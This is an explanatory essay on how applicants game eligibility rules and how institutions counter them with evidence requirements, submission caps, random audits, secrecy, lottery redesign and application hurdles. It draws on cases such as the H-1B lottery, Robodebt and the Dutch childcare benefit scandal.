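One example is a housing authority that favours disabled people and people without a bad tenancy record. A certificate can prove that an applicant is disabled, but it can't show that she has never had trouble with a landlord. Telling her to submit every document doesn't help, because the authority can't tell whether she has left any out.

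Huang and Lee call a priority certifiable if everyone entitled to it can produce evidence that people not entitled to it can't. An authority that sees only proof of what applicants have, such as a disability, can't enforce a rule that lowers priority for rent arrears, because applicants won't mention their arrears. Proof that something is absent, such as a clean tenancy record, can't support a rule that raises priority for a disability.

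Suppose the authority gives 2 points for disability and 2 for a clean tenancy record. A disabled applicant with a clean record should have 4 points. If she can send only her disability certificate, the authority can't distinguish her from a disabled applicant with a bad record, who should have 2. Huang and Lee propose giving each applicant the lowest score deserved by anyone who could have sent the same evidence, so both get 2. Nobody then gets more priority than they deserve, but the applicant with the clean record loses 2 points. To restore them, the authority needs evidence of both her disability and her clean record. It could, for instance, check a register of tenancies itself.

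An authority could instead reserve some homes for particular groups. An applicant for a home reserved for disabled people must prove that she is disabled, but not where she ranks against everyone else. Reserving homes changes who gets one, even when all the evidence is perfect. Suppose three applicants have clean records and 4 points each. One is disabled, one is homeless and one is a veteran with a family. With two homes available, each has a two-thirds chance. If the authority reserves one home for disabled people and the other for homeless people, the veteran has no chance. The authority therefore can't determine which design is right by collecting better documents.

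Huang and Lee assume that documents are genuine and accurate. That is plausible for a passport or a court record, but less so for a letter from a sympathetic doctor. The organ allocation system relied on hospital staff to report truthfully, and some German hospitals reported dialysis that had never taken place.

Checking documents also takes staff time, although an office may not need to check them all. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) simulates school admissions in which officials check a claim to priority only when it could affect the outcome. This produced the same assignment as checking every claim as it arose, with 36.1% fewer checks when all claims were valid and 28.6% fewer when 30% were invalid.

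Officials can't safely check only the pupils who end up using their claimed priority. A pupil with a false claim might push a second pupil out of one school, then move to another where he needs no priority. By then, the second pupil may have displaced a third elsewhere.

### When written evidence becomes cheap

Research proposals and personal statements are also evidence, and before AI they took so long to write that few people sent dozens of them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), which funds medical research, found that AI tools had let some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. From late September 2025, it therefore limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. NIH said that such large numbers could unfairly strain its reviewers, and that relatively few researchers would exceed the limit.

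NIH also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed". The University of California, San Francisco, requires its researchers to certify that their applications comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The AI rule is much harder to enforce than the cap, because NIH can count applications but can't be sure how much of each one AI wrote.

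A cap on submissions may also improve their quality. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that researchers who can submit only a few papers will choose their best, provided they can judge their own work. The journal doesn't have to measure quality, detect AI or charge a fee. Submissions to the journal Organization Science rose by 42% after the launch of ChatGPT, mostly because of papers with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review. Researchers could get around a cap by submitting under colleagues' names. A public administration journal that will allow three submissions a year from January 2027 plans to count each paper against every listed author, which would make this harder.

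A cap limits the number of applications but doesn't make any one of them more informative. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who sees each applicant's work history and a written report that the applicant can polish. It assumes that, among applicants with similar histories, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job. When the model counts the effort applicants put into their reports, the best hiring rule approaches one that ignores the reports as polishing ability becomes more unequal. While the reports are still worth using, the employer can hire people with the strongest histories without one and let some of the others compete by writing one. A grant agency could use a similar scheme, but work history is a poor guide to newcomers, and they would depend on a written route that offers fewer places as polishing ability becomes more unequal.

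Admissions officers may still be able to discount some of the polish that AI adds. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used commercial detection tools on university applications and found that 56% of applicants in the latest cycle had sent at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI. AI improved the essays, but universities admitted these applicants less often than similar applicants who had not used it. Admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they rated essays lower when they suspected it. This suspicion makes gaming less attractive, but it also harms honest applicants whose style resembles AI writing.

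### Random audits

Officials can deter lies without checking everyone, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false claim brings a benefit worth G. With probability p an official audits the claim, takes back the benefit and imposes a fine F. Lying does not pay if

(1 − p)·G ≤ p·F

or, rearranged,

p ≥ G / (G + F)

For a £300 grant and a £900 fine, the council has to audit at least a quarter of applicants. If an audit uncovers only half of all lies, it has to audit half of the applicants. With perfect audits, raising the fine to £2,700 would reduce the necessary share to 10%.

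In the earlier example of a grant for households with low incomes, 200 households understated their incomes and cost the council £60,000. If an audit costs £40, checking a quarter of the 1,200 eligible households would cost £12,000, so audits that deterred all 200 would save far more than they cost. But the inspectors would then find almost no fraud, and a councillor who judged them by how much they found might cut their budget, making it profitable for households to understate their incomes again.

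The formula also shows why Medicare's early audits of private insurers were so weak. Medicare reclaimed money only for the members it sampled. If the only penalty is repayment, F is zero and p has to be 1, so the auditor must check every claim. Applying a sample's error rate to all of an insurer's members would have roughly the same effect as auditing them all, so the court ruling against that method matters a lot.

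Every false claim that could succeed needs some chance of an audit, even if it doesn't look suspicious. If the council audited only households that reported incomes just below the limit, those who lied would soon learn to report less. The council can save money by ignoring statements that bring no advantage. In *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026), people make high or low claims on a fixed fund, and the penalty applies only to false high claims. Because the fund is fixed, what someone gains by exaggerating also depends on what others claim and on which of their claims the auditors correct.

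Research on such checks goes back to the 1970s. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes early work on lenders who pay to verify a borrower's returns. It also describes a 2021 paper by Estornell and colleagues on how to use a limited audit budget when people misreport their traits to obtain resources.

Audits can also make a gradual rule possible where small lies would otherwise carry no penalty. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, the chance of detection rises with the size of the lie, and the fine has a fixed part that applies to lies of any size. If each faked point adds 2 percentage points to the chance of detection, and the fixed part of the fine is five times the benefit, the expected fine for a small lie is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 times the benefit per faked point. The council can then let the chance of a grant rise by 10 percentage points with each point, as in the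 earlier example.

In practice, fines have an upper limit. A fine that a poor family can't pay may deter it no more than a smaller one, and a large fine may keep honest families from applying because they fear an official will mistake an error for a lie. Audits also deter people only if they know about them, so a council that audits a quarter of applicants without telling anyone will catch some liars but deter few.

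### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy costs almost nothing to introduce and can reduce gaming, as it did in the Kenyan experiment. But the formula has to stay hidden from everyone who could exploit it, including local officials, as the manipulation in Colombia showed.

People can also learn about a hidden rule from past decisions. Neighbours compare who got a grant, and universities often publish the previous year's cut-offs. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. They prove that hiding the rule can lead to many more mistakes than publishing it, by a factor that can grow with how long people remember old rules. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that secrecy usually leads to more mistakes.

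In the £1,000 grant example, a published cut-off of 59 selects the right people because those with natural scores of 50 to 58 know they have to raise their scores. Suppose the council instead keeps the new cut-off secret and everyone assumes it is still 50. People at 41 to 49 fake a score of 50 and get nothing. The 900 people at 50 to 58 think they already qualify, so they leave their scores alone and get nothing either. Secrecy keeps the grant from the gamers, but it also excludes most of the people near the cut-off whom the council wanted to help. A designer who corrects for gaming needs to know what applicants believe the rule is, and that is easier when the rule is public.

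Secrecy also conflicts with the right, in many countries, of people turned down by a public agency to know why, so that they can correct a mistake or appeal. If the agency tells an applicant that owning a motorcycle counted against her, it reveals part of the formula. After enough such letters, applicants or their advisers could work out much of the rest. But if the agency doesn't give a reason, she can't correct an error such as being listed as the owner of her brother's motorcycle.

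An agency may also want secrecy for its own reasons. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that officials and companies can use the risk of gaming as an excuse to hide bias, errors or careless design. The public depends on these decision-makers to act on its behalf but can't check whether they do. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that courts and regulators should not accept claims about gaming without checking them, and that disclosure may do more good than harm even when the claims are true.

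They propose giving different audiences different information. An agency can publish its error rates and a breakdown of its decisions by social group without helping anyone game the rule. If one group has far more wrongful refusals than another, the agency should have to explain why or disclose more. The council could likewise tell each household which recorded facts it used and let the household correct them, while showing the weights only to an independent auditor. Applicants could still compare letters, but someone outside the council could test whether the formula works.

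Secrecy is therefore most useful for details that honest applicants don't need, such as which claims the council will audit this month, and least useful for rules they must understand to claim what they are due.

### One entry per person in the H-1B lottery

Sometimes a designer can remove the reward for gaming while publishing the whole rule. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers. The law allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Far more people want one, so employers register the workers they hope to hire, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery.

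NAFSA, an association for international education, explains that USCIS used to enter every registration in the lottery, so a worker registered by several employers had several chances. If each entry had a 20% chance, four independent entries would give her about a 59% chance of being selected at least once. Some workers had several real job offers, but employers could also cooperate to register the same person repeatedly. In February 2024 the Department of Homeland Security changed the regulation, adopting a method it calls "beneficiary centric" (DHS 2024). Since the lottery that March, USCIS has entered each person once, however many employers register her, and has used passports to identify people.

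The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reports the official registration counts. The number of distinct people registered comes from MyAttorneyUSA (2025) for the first two years and from Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* for the third.

| Lottery for fiscal year | Entries per person | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people with more than one | Different people |
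|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One for each registration | 758,994 | 408,891 | about 446,000 |
| 2025 | One | 470,342 | 47,314 | about 442,000 |
| 2026 | One | 343,981 | 7,828 | about 339,000 |

In the last lottery under the old rule, roughly 96,000 people had more than one registration, averaging more than four each. A year later, registrations for people with more than one had fallen by 88%, although the total number of people registered had hardly changed. This is strong evidence that most of the extra registrations were made to improve the odds, since employers with real jobs to offer could still register the same worker under the new rule, but few did.

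The registration fee was still $10 in the first year, according to EB-5 Insights (2024), so a higher fee can't explain that year's fall. USCIS was also investigating fraud and revoking visa petitions, which may have scared off some employers. But investigations alone would probably not have caused so large a drop in a single year, and in the same year that extra registrations became useless.

The following year's fall is harder to attribute to the new rule, although officials did so. The number of different people registered fell by almost a quarter, and limiting each person to one entry doesn't discourage an employer from registering someone once. The fee later rose to $215, which Adams and Reese, another law firm, thinks made employers more selective.

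DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) has since added a new proxy to the lottery by making the odds depend on the wage offered. The government sorts job offers into four levels by comparing them with pay for similar work in the same area. Offers at the lowest level get one entry in the lottery and those at the highest get four, according to the National Law Review. In the first lottery under this rule, for fiscal year 2027, registrations fell by another 38.5%, to 211,600, and only 17.7% of those selected were at the lowest level, according to Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached*. Employers also faced a new $100,000 fee for some workers, so the weighting may explain only part of the fall.

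An employer can now improve a worker's odds by paying her more, which is probably what the government wants. But it could also describe her job as a lower-paid occupation, so that the same salary counts as a higher wage level. USCIS seems to have anticipated this. A specialist quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, points out that employers must now answer questions on the petition form about the criteria behind the wage level, which suggests that officials may check whether the level fits the job.

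## Who bears the cost of gaming and of preventing it

Gaming can harm people who took no part in it, such as the Danish pupils who lost school places to applicants with false addresses. Higher cut-offs, document checks and audits make gaming less worthwhile, but honest applicants also face them, and some fail or give up.

### What qualified people pay under a stricter rule

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost of a rule to the people it is meant to select its social burden:

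social burden = average, over everyone who meets the true criterion, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted

Someone already past the cut-off adds nothing to the burden, but someone who gives up because reaching it would take too much effort or money is still counted as if they had spent the full amount.

In the earlier example, a £300 grant is meant for households with a need score of 50 or more, and raising a score by m points costs 12·m² pounds. For a second group, perhaps people who read poorly or can't take time off work, the same increase costs twice as much. Each group has 100 households at every score from 40 to 59, and every household that can profit from raising its score does so.

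| Cut-off | Group | Wrongly given the grant | Wrongly refused | Social burden per deserving household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Lower cost | 500 | 0 | £0 |
| 50 | Higher cost | 300 | 0 | £0 |
| 53 | Lower cost | 200 | 0 | £16.80 |
| 53 | Higher cost | 0 | 0 | £33.60 |
| 55 | Lower cost | 0 | 0 | £66 |
| 55 | Higher cost | 0 | 200 | £132 |

Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this conflict between accuracy and the burden on qualified people is general. If people can game a rule, an institution must raise its cut-off to classify them more accurately than the ordinary rule does. A higher cut-off never makes acceptance easier for anyone, and it makes acceptance harder for qualified people below it. The most accurate rule therefore places the largest burden on qualified people of any rule worth considering.

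The burden also becomes more unequal as the cut-off rises. At a cut-off of 53, every deserving household in both groups gets the grant, but those in the second group spend twice as much to get it. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) shows that a common test of fairness misses this kind of difference, because it compares only how likely qualified people in each group are to be accepted. At 55, deserving households in the second group with scores of 50 and 51 go without the grant because getting it would cost them more than it is worth.

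A group can also be worse off because its qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming therefore places a greater burden on creditworthy Black applicants than on creditworthy white ones. Milli and colleagues had to assume how hard it is to raise a score by a point, so they can't say how large the extra burden is in practice.

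Even within a group, a cut-off treats similar people differently. With the cut-off at 55, a household in the first group pays £12 for its grant if it is at 54 and £300 if it is at 50. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that every fixed cut-off has this defect, which is another reason to consider letting the chance of a grant rise gradually.

The conflict between accuracy and burden may be less severe when a designer can choose among proxies. Milli and colleagues assume that the burden of a change depends only on how much more likely it makes the person look to qualify. In practice, one proof of poverty may take a morning to obtain, while an equally convincing one may already be in a government database. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found in experiments on real data that rules with similar accuracy could impose very different burdens, and that the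 most accurate rules tended to impose less burden than moderately accurate ones. A council should therefore look for a proof that is easier to provide before it accepts a higher burden.

### When having to apply helps the poor

A burden on applicants can be useful if it discourages people the service isn't meant for. Economists have argued since the 1970s that a queue or a dull task can keep the rich out of an aid programme, because their time is worth more money. But as Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, losing an hour's pay may hurt a poor person more, even though the pay is lower. A longer journey may also be harder for the poor if they walk and the rich take a bus.

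*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of making households apply in person for a cash programme that the government was extending in 400 Indonesian villages. The programme was for roughly the poorest 5% of households and paid about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, chosen at random, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that might be poor, interviewing them at home and enrolling those that passed a proxy means test. In the other half, households had to apply at a registration site, which cost them about $1.70 on average in travel, waiting time and lost work.

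Poor households were much more likely to apply than rich ones. About 61% of households at the 5th percentile of spending per person applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received the benefit where people had to apply, compared with 7% where officials chose whom to interview. In the richer half of the population, 1% received it where people had to apply and 2.5% where officials chose.

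Among households with similar possessions, those that spent less were more likely to apply, so requiring households to apply helped to separate families that the poverty formula could not. Another report on the research, *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, found that this method also had lower administrative costs than the usual procedure.

The hurdle worked mainly because richer families expected to fail the test and didn't go to register. Before registration, facilitators held meetings where they explained that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions. Officials also interviewed most of the applicants who passed at the site again at home, where about 68% passed. Some of the rest had probably hidden possessions, although others had passed the first time by chance. Without a credible check, richer families would have less reason to stay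 away.

Alatas and colleagues randomly varied the distance to the registration site and found that a longer journey reduced applications without selecting for poorer applicants. Even the better method reached few of the people it was meant for. Of the very poor, about four in ten never applied and 84% did not receive the benefit.

### When a hurdle keeps out the wrong people

A hurdle to applying for disability benefits made targeting worse in the United States, where the government closed some of the local Social Security offices that help people apply. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found that after a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%. The largest losses were among applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education.

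Deshpande and Li estimate that a closure led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter in an average postcode area. These figures imply about 33 applications and 16 awards a quarter before the closure, so roughly half of applicants received awards. If all the lost awards would have gone to people who no longer applied, nearly 80% of those people would have qualified. Some of the lost awards may instead reflect people who applied without help and were refused because their files were incomplete, which would be no better for them.

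Distance seems to have mattered less than crowding at the offices that remained open. This makes sense if getting help with the forms matters more to applicants than the length of the journey. In their online appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the standard argument for hurdles can reverse when the hurdle is mental effort. An hour in a queue costs a well-paid person more, whereas a complicated form is a greater burden on someone who struggles with forms, and that difficulty may be part of why she needs the benefit.

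The two studies are compatible. The Indonesian villagers faced a short trip after someone explained the programme to them, and the alternative was an official list that left out many of the poorest. The American closures took help away from people who already had to apply. Anyone designing a hurdle to prevent gaming should therefore ask what it tests. Waiting in line tests how much people want the benefit and how likely they think they are to get it, while a long form also tests how well they can read.

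### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had understated their income while on benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the income in the tax data evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

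Averaging income over the year can make an honest person with irregular work look like a cheat. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The system divides his A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and calculates that he earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, he would appear to owe A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, even though he owes nothing.

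The government treated such figures as debts unless the person supplied other evidence. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The judge called it "a massive failure of public administration" and said ministers and senior officials should have seen that many people on benefits have no steady income. In objections to the settlement, people described hardship, shame at being branded "welfare cheats", and in some cases suicide.

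Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to the people least able to meet it. Some could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Markers on the agency's files were meant to exempt vulnerable people or get them more help, but staff applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed. Someone who had moved house four times since the job ended might find it impossible to clear his name, while someone with old payslips and a confident manner could do so fairly easily.

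The scheme also cost the government far more than it recovered. The government agreed to withdraw the debts, refund the money and pay a settlement of A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later reported that two of six people referred to the commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

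Australia still had real overpayments to recover. About 202,000 members of the class action had debts that the government had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, and the judge thought their claims for compensation were weak. Officials could have used tax data to decide whose records to check, but they were wrong to treat a mismatch as proof of overpayment.

Even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest people than cheats if cheating is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claimants understate their income, and a test flags 90% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It would flag 450 cheats and 950 honest people. Those honest people lose some time if officials then check their payslips, but they may lose their savings if officials bill them without checking.

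### The Dutch childcare benefit

In the Netherlands, parents could claim a benefit that covered part of their childcare fees and had to pay the rest. For years the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not show that she had paid her full share could lose the entire benefit for the year. A gap of a few hundred euros in her records might lead to her having to repay many thousands. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

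In *Speech Michiel van Nispen*, Van Nispen (2024) quoted a mother who was told by letter to repay €125,000. He chaired a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy. It concluded that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens", according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. An earlier inquiry found in 2020 that the handling of the childcare benefit violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government and resigned over it in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since sought compensation.

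The affair shows that heavy penalties can harm honest people who are wrongly accused. The usual argument for such penalties, that they let a service audit fewer people, overlooks this harm. In the earlier example of a £300 grant, auditing a quarter of applicants with a £900 fine deters as much as auditing a tenth with a £2,700 fine. Suppose that auditors mistake 5% of the honest applicants they audit for cheats. Among 2,000 honest applicants, the first policy takes £1,200 (the grant and the fine) from 25 people, and the second takes £3,000 from ten. Both take £30,000 in total. The heavier fine saves the council money on audits, but it doesn't reduce the total loss to honest applicants, and it concentrates that loss on fewer households, which may be ruined by it.

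### Bending the rule for a client

Some professionals falsify records when they see that following a rule would deny someone the help they need. *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (Wynia, Cummins and colleagues, 2000) reports a 1998 survey of 720 American doctors about three ways of getting an insurer to pay for care: exaggerating how ill a patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting symptoms the patient did not have. In the previous year, 39% had used at least one of these tactics "sometimes" or more often. Doctors who thought that good care required gaming the system were more likely to do it, but those who worried more about prosecution for fraud were not noticeably less likely to.

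Caseworkers who help homeless people face a similar choice. Many American cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide who should get scarce supported housing. It adds up a person's answers to questions about such things as abuse, drug use, arrests and emergency hospital visits. Someone who doesn't trust the interviewer may deny all of these and appear to need little help, so some caseworkers coach clients or adjust their answers.

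The argument for doing this is that the questionnaire is only a proxy, and the caseworker may have better evidence. She may have known the client for a year and seen an ambulance come for him. If she leaves a false "no" on the form, the rule will understate his vulnerability, which is not what its designers wanted. Similarly, a doctor can argue that an insurer's list of qualifying symptoms is a crude guide to who needs a scan, and that her duty is to her patient.

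Correcting a false answer makes the record more accurate, so it is not gaming. It is harder to judge a caseworker who enters a false "yes" because the form has no question about what makes her client vulnerable. She is falsifying the record, but doing so may get the right person housed.

The main objection is that only some people have such an advocate. Suppose there are 40 homeless people and 20 flats. Twenty people are highly vulnerable, but only ten say so on the form. Officials can't tell the other ten from the 20 less vulnerable people, so they draw lots among these 30 for any flats left over. Half of each group have a caseworker who knows them well.

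| What the caseworkers do | Highly vulnerable people housed, with a caseworker (of 10) | Highly vulnerable people housed, without one (of 10) | Less vulnerable people housed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answers alone | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Correct only clients whose answers hide high vulnerability | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Raise every client's score | 8 | 4 | 8 |

When caseworkers carefully correct the forms, an average of 16 highly vulnerable people get housed, compared with 13.3 when nobody changes them. This supports careful correction, although it leaves people without a caseworker slightly worse off. If caseworkers raise every client's score, only 12 highly vulnerable people get a flat. A caseworker who sees only her own clients can't easily tell which situation she is in, and she may feel that she has to exaggerate because others do.

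When someone gets a flat or a donor heart by gaming the rules, another person goes without it. Doctors who mislead an insurer may do less harm to any one person, because everyone who pays premiums shares the cost. In both cases, false answers also hide the rule's faults. If caseworkers quietly give high scores to people who deserve help but would otherwise score too low, the questionnaire will appear to work, and nobody will have a reason to add a question that would identify those people.

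An open route for exceptions would avoid this, because the caseworker could write down what the form missed. But open exceptions can also favour people with good advocates, and American heart boards approved nearly every request. A housing agency could limit each organisation to a fixed number of nominations, so that caseworkers have to choose their most urgent clients. It could also send its own staff to interview people whom no organisation represents.

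### Weighing errors and burdens

A designer has to compare several kinds of harm: inclusion errors, which give the benefit to someone outside the intended group; exclusion errors, which deny it to someone inside; and what applicants spend, in money, time or distress, to get through the process. One way is to put a value on each and add them up:

total harm = (inclusion errors × harm of each) + (exclusion errors × harm of each) + costs to applicants + cost of running the checks

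In the example of the two groups and the £300 grant, cut-offs of 53 and 55 both produce 200 mistakes, all inclusion errors at 53 and all exclusion errors at 55. Deserving households spend £50,400 to get their grants at 53 and £99,600 at 55. If the council counts each wrongly paid grant as a loss of £300, the total is £110,400 at 53. The total at 55 would be lower only if the council valued the harm of wrongly refusing a household at less than £54. Few councils would, so 53 is the better cut-off.

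Whether the council should raise the cut-off depends on how bad it considers an inclusion error. Keeping it at 50 causes 600 more inclusion errors than raising it to 53, but saves deserving households the £50,400, or £84 per additional error. If the council counts each wrongly paid grant as a loss of less than £84, it should keep the cut-off at 50. Such a low figure might be reasonable, because a household that naturally scores 47 is hardly better off than one at 50, and most of the money still helps someone who is fairly poor.

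The answer also depends on whose costs count. Households spend £99,600 to reach the cut-off in all three cases. Undeserving households pay all of it when the cut-off is 50, the two groups pay about half each at 53, and deserving households pay all of it at 55. A council that counted all households' spending equally would see no saving from the lower cut-off, while one that followed Milli and colleagues would count only what deserving households pay.

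Milli and colleagues recommend a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that classifies people most accurately. In disaster relief, one of their examples, people who have lost their homes may find it very hard to prove anything, which is a reason to set a low cut-off, but paying false claims leaves less money for them. Milli and colleagues also suggest dropping a requirement if it burdens applicants heavily and adds little accuracy, as a university might do with an expensive entrance test.

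Alatas and colleagues made this kind of calculation for Indonesia, measuring how much each method reduced the poverty gap, which reflects both how many people are poor and how far they fall below the poverty line. For the same budget, requiring people to apply reduced the gap by 29% to 41% more than the usual procedure, even after allowing for the costs to applicants, including those who got nothing. This net reduction in poverty is a better basis for choosing a hurdle than the number of applicants it turns away.

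Officials can't do such a sum if nobody records what honest people lose, and a budget that shows only the money recovered will make harsh enforcement look profitable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind any savings they expect from enforcement, so that the finance department can test them. It also recommended that agencies identify in advance the vulnerable people a scheme would affect, consult front-line staff and advocacy groups, and stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. Those steps would slow the recovery of genuine overpayments a little. They might also have shown the government, before it sent out the Robodebt bills, that many of the people it was about to accuse had simply worked for part of the year.
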